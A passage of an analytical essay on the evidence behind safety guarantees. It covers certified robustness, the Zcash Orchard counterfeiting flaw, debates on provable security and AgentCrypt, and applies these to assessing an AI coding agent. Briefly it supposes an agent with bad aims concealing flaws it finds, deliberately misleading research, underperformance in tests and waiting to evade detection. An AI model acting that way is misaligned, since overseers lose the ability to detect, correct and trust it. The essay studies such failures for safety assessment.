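One method limits how fast a classifier's score can change as its input changes. Suppose the classifier labels a picture "cat" if its score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. If the score changes by at most K for each unit of change in the picture, a picture with score s keeps its label under every change smaller than |s|/K. For example, a picture with a score of 3 when K = 2 is guaranteed to keep its label under any change smaller than 1.5.

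K is hard to keep small. Multiplying the limits for all the layers of a network gives a limit for the whole, but twenty layers with a limit of 2 each give 2²⁰, or about a million, which makes the guaranteed distance tiny. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this by using layers whose limit is 1. Its trained classifiers have 1 to 2 billion parameters, whereas most earlier systems of this type had at most 32 million.

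A different method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of a picture and uses the classifier's most common answer. If the classifier gives that answer with probability p_A, no change smaller than σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A) can alter the result. σ is the amount of noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts the probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 99%, this limit is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. Estimating p_A takes many samples. *RRISE* (2026) notes that certifying 50,000 pictures with up to 100,000 samples each took more than 1,500 hours on graphics processors.

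These distances are small. If each pixel's three colour values run from 0 to 1, turning one pixel from black to white is a change of √3, or about 1.73, which is more than the guaranteed distance of 1.16. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), certified distances are typically too small to cover even changes that people cannot see, and no defence yet combines proof, practical robustness and scalability.

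Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call the verification of neural networks "an open problem". A typical task in their competition involves one classifier, one picture and a limit on how much the picture can change. A tool earns 10 points for proving that the property holds or finding a counterexample, and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

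The organisers also had to account for rounding errors, which many verification tools ignore by assuming exact arithmetic. Earlier competitions allowed for these errors by accepting counterexamples that missed a condition very slightly. One tool could then prove that no counterexample existed while another found one, and the organisers could in principle have had to count both answers as correct. Under the 2026 rules, only a counterexample that meets every condition exactly can overturn another tool's proof. Even so, a case very close to the boundary may give a different result on another computer.

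Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certificates do not yet make AI systems secure. A certificate guarantees that small changes to a picture will not alter its label, but the label may already be wrong. If an attacker has altered a picture of a cat so that the classifier labels it "dog", the altered picture can have a certificate too. If a classifier gave every picture the same label, every picture could be certified. Each certificate also covers only one way of measuring change, so an attacker may be able to get around it by rotating a picture instead of adjusting its pixels.

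Cullen and colleagues accept the objection that a partial guarantee is still an improvement, but worry that people who hear the word "guarantee" will neglect other precautions. They criticize how developers present and use certificates, not the mathematics. If a company knows that the original picture was clean and correctly labelled, and that attackers can make only the certified kind of change, the certificate gives it the protection it needs.

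The coding company cannot easily use certificates of this type, because the distance between two programs is a poor guide to how differently they behave. Changing one character can make a safe program dangerous, while a completely rewritten file may still do the same thing. But the company can prove narrower statements about the ordinary software around the agent. It might prove that its permission system never lets the agent's account change the files that contain the checks, whatever the agent requests. Its testers could then focus on the parts of the system that have no proof.

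## Failures that nobody would notice

Continued monitoring worked in Singh's study because the monitor could see each violation. In an undetected failure, the guarantee breaks without any sign that its users would see. OCB2's users, for example, saw no sign of trouble in the fourteen years before Inoue and Minematsu broke it. In 2026, users of a cryptocurrency learned that they might never find out whether anyone had exploited a flaw like this before it was found.

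### A missing constraint in Zcash

Zcash is a cryptocurrency whose coins, called ZEC, can be held in a shielded pool, where the public record doesn't show the amounts or the people involved in payments. Each shielded payment carries a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the payment obeys the rules and reveals nothing else about it. Developers write the rules as a long list of equations, called a circuit. The network accepts any payment that satisfies the equations, so it doesn't enforce a rule whose equation is missing.

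Orchard, which became the largest shielded pool, opened on 31 May 2022 with such a gap. A sum of money in Orchard is called a note. Anyone who spends a note has to publish a number called a nullifier, computed from the note and one of the owner's secret keys. The network rejects a nullifier that has appeared before, so nobody can spend the same note twice. But a different key would give a different nullifier, so the circuit also has to check that the payer used the right key. OSV's *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46* (2026), a security advisory, explains how this check failed:

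1. The payer's secret keys determine a number v. The note's address contains two points on an elliptic curve, g and p, where p = v × g.
2. The circuit multiplies g by v and checks that the result is p. A payer with the wrong key gets the wrong v and should fail.
3. The equations made sure that the main part of the multiplication used the same point throughout, but nothing required that point to be g. A cheat with the wrong v could substitute a point b for which v × b = p.

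A small example shows how this works, using multiplication that keeps only the remainder after division by 13. If g = 2 and the right v is 5, then p = 10. A cheat whose false key gives v = 7 should fail, because 7 × 2 = 14 leaves a remainder of 1, not 10. But if the cheat replaces g with b = 7, the product is 49, which leaves a remainder of 10, and the check passes. Each new false key gives a new nullifier, so the cheat can spend the same note repeatedly.

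Honest software always supplies g, so ordinary use would never have exposed the gap. *Audit of Zcash* (2026), zkSecurity's review of the corrected code, describes a missing link of this type as "invisible on the happy path", that is, when everyone follows the rules.

Shielded Labs, a nonprofit that supports Zcash's development, hired the security researcher Taylor Hornby in April 2026 to look for flaws. *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026) reports that Hornby found the flaw on 29 May while examining the circuit with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, released the day before. With the model's help, he wrote a complete exploit that produced unlimited counterfeit coins on a private test network. Developers disabled Orchard payments about three days later and restored them on 3 June with a corrected circuit.

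Nobody can tell from the cryptography whether someone had used the flaw before then. A nullifier made with a false key looks like any other, and the zero-knowledge proof hides the key. Wilcox and colleagues think earlier use was unlikely because experts had missed the flaw through years of scrutiny, Hornby was searching for this kind of problem with the newest tools, and the developers closed it quickly. These are reasonable grounds for thinking that few people could have exploited it, but they don't show whether any of those people did. A successful counterfeiter would have had good reason to keep quiet. Wilcox and colleagues write that users should not have to rely on their assessment.

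The flaw also allowed theft. Someone who knew the private details of a note could spend it without the owner's spending key. The owner would later find the money gone but, according to OSV, could not necessarily distinguish this from an ordinary theft of the key.

### What an accounting rule can reveal

Zcash has a rule called the turnstile, under which no more money can leave a pool than has entered it. A counterfeiter could have made any number of false coins inside the Orchard pool, but could have withdrawn only as many as the pool's balance allowed, at the expense of its other users. Two accounts of the flaw that seem to conflict are therefore both correct. Shielded Labs wrote of unlimited counterfeiting within Orchard, while The Defiant's *Shielded Labs Proposes New Zcash Upgrade to Prove ZEC Supply* reports that the Zcash Foundation said nobody could have increased the total supply.

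The Foundation also said the turnstile had confirmed that the total supply was intact. Users can learn little about Orchard from this, because the turnstile blocks a withdrawal only if it would take the pool's recorded balance below zero, and Orchard still held millions of coins.

In June, Wilcox and colleagues proposed opening a new pool and requiring every coin leaving Orchard to pass through the turnstile. The upgrade, called Ironwood, took effect on 28 July. Galaxy Research, part of an investment company, explains that Orchard no longer accepts deposits or internal transfers, so holders must withdraw their coins to use them. Orchard held about 3.66 million ZEC at the time, worth roughly $1.7 billion. About 11% of that had moved to the new pool by 30 July.

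Suppose a counterfeiter had added 100,000 false coins to Orchard before the repair. Users would believe they held 3.76 million coins there, but only 3.66 million could leave. The rule limits the damage immediately, but reveals the fraud only when someone tries to withdraw coins beyond the limit. That person may be honest, because the counterfeiter may have cashed out months earlier. Galaxy Research notes that whoever leaves last bears any shortfall, which gives owners a reason to move early. They also have a reason to wait, because a payment is easier to trace while few people use the new pool.

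The turnstile may never show whether someone used the flaw. ZODL, the lab that maintains the protocol, explains in *When will the migration to Ironwood be complete?* that some coins will stay in Orchard permanently because their owners have lost the keys. If owners had lost 150,000 coins, all 100,000 false coins could leave without reaching the limit. Because false coins could take the place of lost ones, emptying Orchard without a shortfall wouldn't prove that nobody had used the flaw, although Galaxy Research expects it would. ZODL says an incomplete migration doesn't mean there could be extra coins. The turnstile protects the total supply, but it can't show that every coin still in Orchard is genuine.

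### Earlier flaws in Zcash

Zcash had already disclosed a counterfeiting flaw in 2019. Its first shielded pool, Sprout, needed a public key, and anyone who kept the key's secret counterpart could forge proofs. Sophos (2019) describes how six trusted people generated the key in parts in October 2016, using new computers with the network chips removed, and then destroyed the computers. These precautions protected the secret, but the algorithm that generated the key was flawed. It produced extra values. OSV's *CVE-2019-7167* (2019) explains that a cheat could use them to bypass a consistency check and turn a proof of one statement into an apparently valid proof of another.

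The mistake came from an influential research paper that several other cryptocurrencies relied on. Zcash engineer Ariel Gabizon noticed it on 1 March 2018 while preparing a conference talk (*Zcash Discloses Vulnerability That Could Have Allowed 'Infinite Counterfeit' Cryptocurrency*, 2019). Fortune (2019) reports that four insiders kept it secret and included a fix in a planned upgrade on 28 October. They told the public the following February.

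A counterfeiter could have exploited either flaw without being detected. Gabizon found the first by chance, and users learned of it eleven months later. The second was found by Hornby, who was paid to search for flaws, and users heard about it within a week.

A third flaw shows that detecting past exploitation can depend on the records a system keeps. According to Particle News' *Zcash Releases v6.12.0 To Patch Critical Sprout-Pool Bug*, a fault dating from July 2020 let one of the programs that run the network skip its checks of Sprout proofs. Developers fixed it in 2026. The proofs were still in the public record, so anyone could recheck them. According to *Security Disclosure*, a post on Zcash's forum, rechecking showed that nobody had exploited the fault. Rechecking Orchard's old proofs would not help, because forged proofs would satisfy the same faulty equations.

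### When a quiet record is evidence

Companies often point out that a system has run for a year without an incident. Bayes's rule shows how much this should change an assessor's mind. Let b be the chance, before the year begins, that the guarantee is broken, and let d be the probability that a break would show within the year. If a sound guarantee never causes an alarm, the chance that the guarantee is broken after a quiet year is

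b(1 − d) / [b(1 − d) + (1 − b)]

Suppose 1,000 companies make the same kind of claim and 200 of their guarantees are broken, so b is 20%. If d is 90%, 180 of the broken guarantees come to light during the year, leaving 20 among the 820 companies with no known failure, or about 2%. If d is only 5%, just 10 come to light, leaving 190 among 990, or about 19%.

| Chance that a break would show in a year | Chance that the guarantee is broken after 1 quiet year | After 10 quiet years |
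|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4% | Practically zero |
| 50% | 11% | 0.02% |
| 5% | 19% | 13% |
| 0% | 20% | 20% |

At 5% a year, it would take about 45 quiet years to provide as much reassurance as one quiet year at 90%.

The figures in the last column hold only if a break is equally likely to show in every year, but some faults would never show. Suppose half of the original 20% comes from faults that would show with 90% probability each year, and half from faults that nobody would ever notice. One quiet year lowers the total to about 12%, but further quiet years can't lower it below about 11%, because only the invisible faults remain. An old system with a perfect record may therefore be no more trustworthy than it was after its second year.

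For the coding agent, d depends on whether a broken guarantee leads to damage during the year and whether anyone notices. If a broken guarantee has a 50% chance of causing a data exposure within the year, and the company would notice 40% of exposures, then d is 20%. A year in which the company notices no exposure lowers the probability that the guarantee is broken only from 20% to about 17%. The 50% figure would be lower for an agent that waits for a better opportunity.

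The company can estimate the second figure by planting harmless exposures of made-up customer data and counting how many its staff report. If they report 8 of 20, the 40% estimate is plausible for exposures like the planted ones. Better monitoring would make a future year without reports stronger evidence that no data was exposed, but it would not strengthen the evidence from last year unless the company had kept records it could search again, as Zcash had for Sprout.

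### Signals to build in beforehand

A developer can therefore go through the ways its safety argument might fail and ask what anyone would see in each case.

| Fault | Would it show? | Signal to build in beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Visible damage, such as deleted customer data | Usually, though the cause may be unclear | A record that links every released change to the task that produced it |
| Subtly poor research by an AI model | Rarely, because it looks like honest error or slow progress | An independent team that repeats a random sample of the work |
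| Deliberate underperformance in tests | Rarely, because it looks like a lack of ability | A forecast of the score, written before the test, and a comparison with the model's everyday work |
| A checker that has stopped working | No, because a broken checker and a clean system both produce no alarms | Known bad examples sent through the checker every day |
| A deployment that has drifted from its description | No, because the product still works | A safety argument that expires unless someone renews it |

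Visible damage helps the assessor only if someone can trace it to its cause. A customer whose data disappears may blame a faulty disk, just as a victim of the Orchard flaw might have blamed a stolen key. If the company can trace the deletion to a change the agent made, it can count the incident against its safety argument.

Poor research by an AI model matters when a developer uses the model to study, for example, the safety of its next model. Suppose the model produces 1,000 results a year and 2% of them are deliberately misleading. An independent team repeats 50 at random and recognises a misleading result 80% of the time. Its chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.8)⁵⁰, or about 55%. If the team initially thought there was a 20% chance that the model was misleading people at this rate, finding none would lower that to about 10%. This is useful evidence from checking a twentieth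 of the work, but it would be much weaker if the model misled people only on the few questions that mattered most.

Underperformance is harder to see because assessors expect some models to fail, but they can compare a model's score with a forecast. If three earlier models scored 30%, 40% and 50% on a test, and a newer model that is better at everything else scores 35%, the developer needs to explain the low score. The same is true if the model fails a programming test but regularly does similar work for customers. Neither comparison would reveal a model that performed only slightly below its ability, so the developer still needs the extra training that Clymer and colleagues require.

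The bad examples used to test a checker should include the cheating it is supposed to stop. Sending thousands of valid payments through Orchard would have shown only that the circuit accepted valid payments. A daily test with a payment that lacked a valid proof might have revealed the Sprout fault within a day, instead of after more than five years. Sprout also had a backup in Zebra, a second program that runs the network. Particle News reports that Zebra did not have the fault and would have split from any chain containing an invalid payment. The coding company could get a similar signal by running two independently written checkers and investigating every disagreement, though both might miss a flaw that neither team had considered.

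A company can change its deployment bit by bit and keep citing the same safety argument if the argument stays in force until someone objects. An expiry date limits this. For example, the argument could lapse every three months unless the people responsible confirm that its description is still accurate, so that the claim ends if they forget to check.

### Why nobody looks

A visible fault can go unnoticed if nobody has a reason to look for it. Schneier on Security's *Critical Zcash Vulnerability Found and Fixed* (2026) says Hornby found the Orchard flaw "fast enough to be embarrassing". His job was specifically to break the system. Better AI tools clearly helped him too, and lack of attention was not the only reason the flaw had been missed, since experts had already studied the circuit.

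The people who know a system best often lose money if they find a serious flaw. ZEC lost more than half its value after the Orchard disclosure, according to The Block's *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability* (2026). The coding company's engineers may own shares whose price depends on the agent's reputation. An insurer that would pay for a data exposure has a better reason to fund the search for flaws.

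Secrecy also reduces the number of people who can find a fault. The Zcash team had a good reason to hide the first counterfeiting flaw, because anyone who learned of it could have used it. The team said it kept the flaw secret "even from our own engineers", CyberScoop reports. But other cryptocurrencies had copied the flaw. The team warned two of them, Komodo and Horizen, and set a 90-day deadline for telling the public. It did not warn a third, Bitcoin Private. Fortune reports that the Zcash researcher Sean Bowe saw no responsible way to do so before the public announcement. In 2026, the secrecy lasted only days, but The Defiant reports complaints that a small group of engineers, miners and exchanges had arranged the emergency repair in private.

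A coding company has similar reasons to keep the details of its checks from the public. It can still show them to outside reviewers under a confidentiality agreement that lets the reviewers publish their findings after a fixed date.

A certificate can discourage people from looking further, especially if its name implies more than it covers. Zcash's elaborate key ceremony might have convinced onlookers that the team had dealt with the main danger. The label "formally verified", which now applies to Ironwood, could have the same effect. The Block quotes Bowe as saying the project had eliminated "all sources of undetectable counterfeiting bugs". Two weeks earlier, zkSecurity had described the limits of its own machine-checked proof of the repaired Orchard circuit. Its staff had translated the circuit by hand with AI assistance, so they could have proved something about a slightly different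 circuit.

In one case, the AI-written translation hid a flaw in the original code. One of the circuit's hash functions is insecure when its input is empty, but the translation required at least one piece of input, so the proof succeeded. The flaw did no harm because Orchard never uses an empty input. zkSecurity reported it anyway, and was working on a proof that could be matched to the real circuit by a program.

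Outside review and disclosure have nevertheless achieved a lot in a short time. Developers repaired Orchard in five days and replaced it in about sixty. OSV's advisory identifies the exact programming mistake, so other projects can search their own code for it. The public repair also prompted developers to attempt proofs they might otherwise have put off. In The Block's *ZEC jumps 12% as Zcash nears mathematical proof against hidden counterfeit bugs* (2026), they say that AI assistance cut the time needed for verification from years to weeks.

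The terms of a review affect what it can find. zkSecurity had two reviewers for one week, and its client told it to leave out components that Orchard did not use, including one with known serious flaws. That was sensible for a one-week review. But if the coding company chose the scope of every review, it could keep reviewers from examining the same weak part of its system for years. Its customers could ask for a contract that lets the reviewers choose part of the scope and requires the company to publish a list of everything they did not examine.

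## How much trust security proofs have earned

Zcash's developers responded to the Orchard flaw by trying to prove more about their circuits. Cryptographers have argued for over twenty years about how much trust such proofs deserve. In *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, Koblitz and Menezes (2004) wrote that the theorem-proof style of mathematics "is of limited relevance here" and often leads to misleading papers. When the *Journal of Cryptology* printed their paper, the editor wrote in an *Editor's Note* (2007) that it belonged to a new category, "position papers", and that some cryptographers thought it unsuitable for the journal.

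### The case for and against

Koblitz and Menezes agree that security proofs make authors more precise and let testers concentrate on the attacks that a theorem leaves open. A designer who can't complete a reduction may also have found a weak point in the scheme. But Koblitz and Menezes object to cryptographers presenting proofs as guarantees. Practitioners may then trust a product without knowing which idealised assumptions the proof needed.

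In *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, Goldreich (2006) called these criticisms "utterly wrong" and argued that cryptography needs rigour more than any other discipline because it deals with adversaries. An adversary acts after the designer has finished, and usually does something the designer did not expect. So the designer's intuition is a poor guide, but a valid inference holds whatever the adversary tries.

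Goldreich also thinks critics blame proofs for flaws in definitions. One old definition of secure encryption required only that nobody could find the secret key. A scheme that sends every message unencrypted satisfies it, because the messages reveal nothing about the key. Another required that nobody could recover the whole message, so a scheme could satisfy it while encrypting only the second half. Designers proved that real schemes met such definitions, and attackers later broke the schemes. Goldreich thinks the great advance of the 1980s was that cryptographers learned to define security properly before building anything.

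He adds that some things are believable only because of a proof. When researchers first defined the zero-knowledge proofs that Zcash now uses, they didn't know whether such proofs could exist for any hard problem, and intuitively it seemed impossible. We can believe they exist because of a theorem based on a much simpler assumption, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

Katz (2007), in *The Koblitz Controversy*, objected to the critics' tone and conclusions but granted that their earlier papers contained "some valid points". In his view, an attack on a scheme that has been proved secure doesn't invalidate the proof, because every proof is relative to a definition of security and no definition suits every setting.

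The two sides differ most over small changes to a proved scheme. Koblitz and Menezes are sometimes willing to assume that a scheme stays secure if its designer leaves out a detail that seems unimportant. Goldreich asks how they can know this when the only known proof depends on that detail. OCB2 supports his objection, since the broken and repaired versions differ by a change to one mask. But designers can also misuse proofs to justify leaving things out. Hugo Krawczyk's key agreement protocol HMQV omitted a check on public keys that the older protocol, MQV, had included to stop a known attack. Krawczyk left it out because his proof did not seem to need it, but Koblitz and Menezes report that the attack worked against some versions of HMQV.

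### Proofs about mathematical systems

Herley and van Oorschot argue in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* that a proof can guarantee something only about a mathematical system, while people use real ones. Only observation can show whether the two are alike enough. They criticise Shoup, who found the gap in the OAEP proof, for writing that with provable security the "only way to attack the cryptosystem is a full-frontal attack" on the hard problem. Shoup's claim is true of the system in the theorem, but an attacker may find another way into the real one.

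A common defence of proofs, which Krawczyk has made, is that no experiment can show that attacks on a design are infeasible, so cryptographers have to reason about a formal description instead. Herley and van Oorschot agree that experiments can't show this, but reply that formal reasoning can't show it about a real system either.

Despite this criticism, proofs are still important because they help researchers learn from attacks. If a proof is valid and its premises are exact, a successful attack must have violated a premise or achieved something that the security definition did not count as a win, so researchers know where to look. If the claim of security was vague, they learn only that the scheme failed. Astronomers similarly discovered Neptune in 1846 because Uranus strayed slightly from its predicted orbit, and they could learn from such a small deviation only because the prediction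 was exact.

### Attacks that a proof rules out

Damgård's *A "proof-reading" of some issues in cryptography* gives the best practical argument for reductions, including those with large tightness gaps. In 1998, Daniel Bleichenbacher broke an older standard for RSA encryption by sending altered ciphertexts to a receiver and studying the error messages. His attack bypassed the RSA problem and would not help anyone invert RSA. If the standard had come with a reduction to RSA that covered such attacks, his method would have yielded an efficient way to invert RSA. Even a loose reduction would therefore have ruled out the attack, although it would not have shown which key size to use. Damgård says that design errors usually let attackers break a system without solving the hard problem.

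A security reduction has to cover what the attacker can actually see. The OAEP padding scheme has a security proof for RSA, but in 2001 James Manger broke a version of it using the time the receiver took to reject a ciphertext, or the type of error it returned. The proof ruled out some attacks but not those that used this information, which programmers had to prevent themselves.

Damgård also defends designers who add a component only to make a proof work, because a component that may look superfluous might stop an attack nobody has discovered. Koblitz and Menezes warn that such additions can complicate a protocol and give attackers new openings. Without a known attack or a better proof, neither side can show whether a particular component prevents attacks or enables them.

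### TLS 1.3

Earlier versions of TLS went through a cycle of proofs, attacks and repairs. For TLS 1.3, published in 2018, researchers analysed successive drafts, so the designers could fix flaws before anyone depended on the protocol.

In 2016, Cas Cremers and three colleagues examined a draft with Tamarin, a program that tries to prove a protocol secure and can produce an attack when the proof fails. They included a proposed feature that let a server ask a client to prove its identity partway through a connection. Tamarin found that an attacker could impersonate the client:

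1. The client connects to a server that the attacker runs, and the attacker connects to an honest server. Both connections end and later resume with stored keys.
2. The attacker passes random numbers between the two resumed connections and reuses the honest server's label for the stored key. The records of the two connections now match, although their keys differ.
3. The honest server asks for proof of identity. The attacker forwards the request, the client signs its record of the connection, and the attacker forwards the signature.
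4. The signature matches the honest server's own record, so the server believes that the attacker is the client.

Each feature seemed reasonable alone, and a human reader could easily have missed how they interact. The final standard prevents the attack by making the signed record also depend on the key.

The analysis missed a simpler problem, which can arise when two devices skip certificates because they already share a secret key. In 2019, Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron showed that if a device uses the same key both to open connections and to accept them, an attacker can send its opening message back to it. The device then connects to itself but treats the connection as one with its partner. For example, a server might send its partner a backup to store, then delete its own copy after receiving a confirmation. If an attacker has reflected the connection, the server may have deleted the only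 copy.

The attacker never learns the key, and ordinary web browsing is unaffected because it relies on certificates. But the proofs had assumed that each shared key belonged to one client and one server, which the standard did not require. Reflection attacks were already well known, but the researchers missed this one because they had simplified the roles of the two devices, much as Lindell had simplified Bluetooth's public keys.

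TLS 1.3 is good evidence that formal analysis improves a design when it starts early, but it doesn't show that the finished proofs covered every permitted use of the protocol.

### An assumption everyone knows is false

The proof for hashed RSA signatures assumes an ideal hash function, called a random oracle. Real hash functions are not ideal, because they are short programs whose outputs are fixed in advance. Proofs that use random oracles are therefore a test of whether an assumption that everyone knows is false can still support reliable conclusions.

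Bellare and Rogaway warned from the start that such a proof did not guarantee the security of a real system. *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* (Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi, 1998) showed that a scheme with such a proof can still have a flaw in its structure. Many cryptographers had believed that any attack would have to exploit a weakness in the particular hash function. A simplified version of the paper's argument takes a secure signature scheme and adds a rule. Before signing a message m, the signer treats m as a program and runs it with m as the input. If the output equals H(m), the signer publishes the secret key.

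Suppose a signer gives away its key whenever the message m is a program that outputs H(m), the hash of m, when run on its own text. With an ideal hash function, H(m) is a random number unrelated to m, so nobody can find such a program except by luck. With a real hash function, an attacker can submit the program that computes H, which outputs H(m) when the signer runs it on its own text. Changing the hash function does not help, because the attacker can submit the program that computes the new one.

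Canetti and colleagues called their schemes "unnatural" and made no claim about the schemes that people used. Damgård describes a more natural example by Jesper Buus Nielsen. To encrypt a message m, the sender picks a random r, encrypts r with an ordinary public-key method, and appends H(r) ⊕ m. If H is an ideal hash function, or random oracle, someone simulating the system can send a meaningless string, such as 0110, and decide later that it encrypts 1010 by declaring that H(r) is 1100. This helps in proofs about adversaries who break into computers after recording their messages. The scheme looks sensible, and other researchers had not designed it to discredit random oracles, but no real hash function allows this simulation, because H(r) is already fixed.

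Cryptographers drew opposite conclusions about random oracles. Goldreich wanted to abolish them because people had come to mistake a useful sanity check for real evidence of security. Koblitz and Menezes, who are usually sceptical about proofs, consider random oracles much safer than some other idealisations, such as the one in Lindell's Bluetooth proof. They pointed to the method's good record. When Damgård wrote his paper, nobody had broken a practical use of the method that later failed.

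### The attack on Fiat–Shamir

That method, which Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published in 1986, replaces a questioner with a hash function. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) explains it with a homework example. A student locks 100 answers in separate boxes, and a professor opens ten at random. If half the answers are wrong, the chance that all ten are right is about 1 in 1,700. To convince people who don't trust the professor, the student hashes the locked answers and uses the result to choose the ten boxes, which anyone can check later. A student working alone could keep changing the answers until the hash picks ten right ones, so real systems make the chance of success on each try far smaller.

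David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved in 1996 that the method is secure if the hash function is ideal. In 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov attacked a commercially available system that used the method. The system lets someone prove that a program produces a certain output from a secret input. It first hashes the program so that nobody can swap it later, then uses further hashes to choose which steps of the calculation to check.

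The researchers wrote a program that contained the hash function. They gave the program its own hash as the secret input, so it could compute the verifier's checks in advance and arrange its calculation to pass them. The verifier then accepted an output that the program had not produced. The researchers could also hide this code inside a useful program, such as one that grades homework, without changing its grades.

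As in the 1998 example, the attack works with every real hash function, because it needs only a program that computes the hash. The proof did not cover this attack because it assumed an ideal hash function, which has no short program that anyone could include.

Polyhedra, the company whose system was vulnerable, quickly released a patch based on the researchers' advice. The patch requires the program being checked to be simpler than the hash function, so that the program can't contain that function. In *How to prove more false statements*, Fenzi (2026) extended the attack to variants of two other proof systems, Spartan and Aurora, in which software converts a program into a list of equations. He proved that computing the first challenge from the equations instead of the program restores the security of the underlying method.

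Experts disagree about the danger. Justin Thaler told Quanta Magazine that he worried more about ordinary programming errors, since users would probably choose more efficient programs than the malicious ones. Ran Canetti thought the attack was "probably a pretty serious" one because complex code is hard to audit. Eylon Yogev believed someone could easily use it to steal money. Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* calls the vulnerable situations "still highly contrived" and practical attacks unlikely.

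The attack should reduce trust in random oracles more for some uses than for others. It is serious wherever an adversary can supply a program that the proof system then proves statements about, which is common in blockchains. It gives no new reason to doubt hashed RSA signatures, because the signer hashes a message without running it. Goldreich was right to warn that something contrived in one setting may be natural in another, but cryptographers who had followed his advice to abolish random oracles would also have given up many schemes that are still unbroken.

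The warning also failed to reach some of the people who needed it. Work on the attack began when the Ethereum Foundation asked Rothblum to comment on a planned prize for breaking Fiat–Shamir proofs that used a particular hash function. He found that the foundation's cryptographers did not know about the earlier counterexamples.

A control argument may contain similar idealisations, such as the assumption that the agent cannot predict the result of a check. That assumption deserves less trust if the agent could compute the result itself.

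### The missing comparison

Goldreich says that schemes based on intuition have failed "way more often" than schemes with clear definitions and rigorous analysis. This may well be true, but he gives no figures. Koblitz and Menezes list flawed proofs without saying how many sound ones there are. Ten failures would be alarming among 100 important proofs but impressive among 5,000. In a *Letter to the Editor of the Notices of the AMS*, Boaz Barak accused Koblitz of generalising from "a handful of anecdotes". Goldreich wrote to the same journal that published flaws are rare, again without giving a count.

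Nobody has measured how often similar schemes fail with and without proofs. If attackers broke 30% of unproved schemes and 15% of proved ones within ten years, a study would need about 120 schemes of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The researchers would also have to match the schemes on other traits, because designers who write proofs may be more careful in other ways, and simple schemes are easier both to prove secure and to build correctly. But attackers may prefer famous schemes, many of which have proofs.

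Herley and van Oorschot note that a secure system without a given precaution doesn't refute the claim that the precaution is necessary for security, since the system might fail tomorrow. Security rules therefore accumulate and rarely disappear. A study of failure rates would help with this problem because researchers can count failures, which makes claims about their rate easier to test.

The evidence for security proofs so far consists of individual cases. These show that proofs can rule out attacks and reveal flaws before release, but they don't show how much safer a proof makes a typical scheme.

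### Why proofs worked in cryptography

Proofs were never the only reason to trust a cryptographic scheme. Menezes (2012), in *Another Look at Provable Security*, stresses the continuing role of "old-fashioned cryptanalysis and sound engineering practices". Four features of cryptography helped people find bad proofs and limit the harm from them, but AI developers can only partly rely on these features.

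Cryptographers usually publish their designs, so Khovratovich and his colleagues could study every step of the system they attacked. AI developers publish much less about their safeguards, and outsiders cannot run a company's deployment. A confidential review of the coding company's checks would involve some outsiders, but far fewer than a published design can attract.

Successful schemes also stay in use long enough for people to study them. Researchers had examined Fiat–Shamir for 39 years before this attack, whereas a developer may replace an AI model within months. The software around the model can last longer, so a proof about the coding company's permission system may remain useful through several versions of the agent, as long as nobody changes the permissions.

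People who break cryptography can gain prizes, publications and a reputation. The same is already true of people who break published AI defences, as Nasr and colleagues showed when they bypassed twelve of them. It is much less true of people who break a private deployment, because they need the company's permission to try and the company may control what they publish.

Finally, engineers can often replace a broken part of a cryptographic system. Polyhedra could change how its system used the hash function and keep the rest. The coding company can just as easily replace a faulty checker or go back to an older agent. But nobody knows how to remove a bad aim from a model that cleanly, and retraining the model creates a new adversary to assess.

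Cryptography also has the advantage that researchers looking for credit often find a flaw before criminals do and want to announce it. But if the coding agent has bad aims and is the first to find the gap in its developer's argument, it has no reason to tell anyone.

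## Two published AI arguments examined

An assessor who applies the checks from cryptography to two AI arguments published in 2025 gets widely different results. One argument is about keeping private records from people who aren't allowed to see them, and the other is about stopping an AI system from sabotaging research.

### The game in AgentCrypt

*AgentCrypt* (Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed at J.P. Morgan for AI agents that handle private data. In one example, an agent is supposed to send Aron's salary to his manager, Alice, but fetches Aaron's by mistake. The tool that fetches the record encrypts it before the agent receives it, and only Aaron's manager holds the key, so Alice can't read the message she gets.

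Every item in the database has a tag specifying who may read it. The encryption is identity-based, so a sender can use a description such as "Aaron's manager" as the public key. A central key issuer gives the matching secret key to whoever fits the description.

An agent that calculates something from the records usually has to read them unencrypted. An ordinary program around the model, called a wrapper, then tracks every item the model reads and shows the answer only to people allowed to see all of those items. Suppose Alice may see her own salary and Bob's, but not Charlie's. She asks the agent to report her salary if Charlie earns more than $100,000, and Bob's otherwise. She may see either figure, but learning which one the agent chose would tell her whether Charlie earns more than $100,000. Because the agent has to read Charlie's salary to answer, the wrapper withholds the answer from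 Alice.

The security game compares two worlds:

- In the real world, the adversary writes the request and controls everything the model outputs. The model can fetch any record, but the adversary cannot alter the wrapper or the encryption.
- In the ideal world, a simulator replies to the adversary and can obtain only the records that the adversary is allowed to see.

The system is secure if the adversary can't tell whether it is in the real world or the ideal one. The ideal world contains no forbidden data, so if the real world looks the same to the adversary, the system can't be leaking any.

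This argument doesn't depend on the model's aims or abilities. A company could replace the model with a much more capable one and the argument would still hold, as long as the wrapper stayed the same.

### Gaps in the definition

Karthikeyan and colleagues state that their systems meet this definition but give no proof. Anyone who tried to write one would find problems with the definition itself.

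In the formal definition, the adversary controls the model by choosing the random numbers that the model uses to pick its words. This amounts to full control only if the model could produce any output. A model that always picks the most likely word doesn't use the random numbers, so choosing them gives the adversary no control. Changing the definition to let the adversary write the outputs directly would easily fix this.

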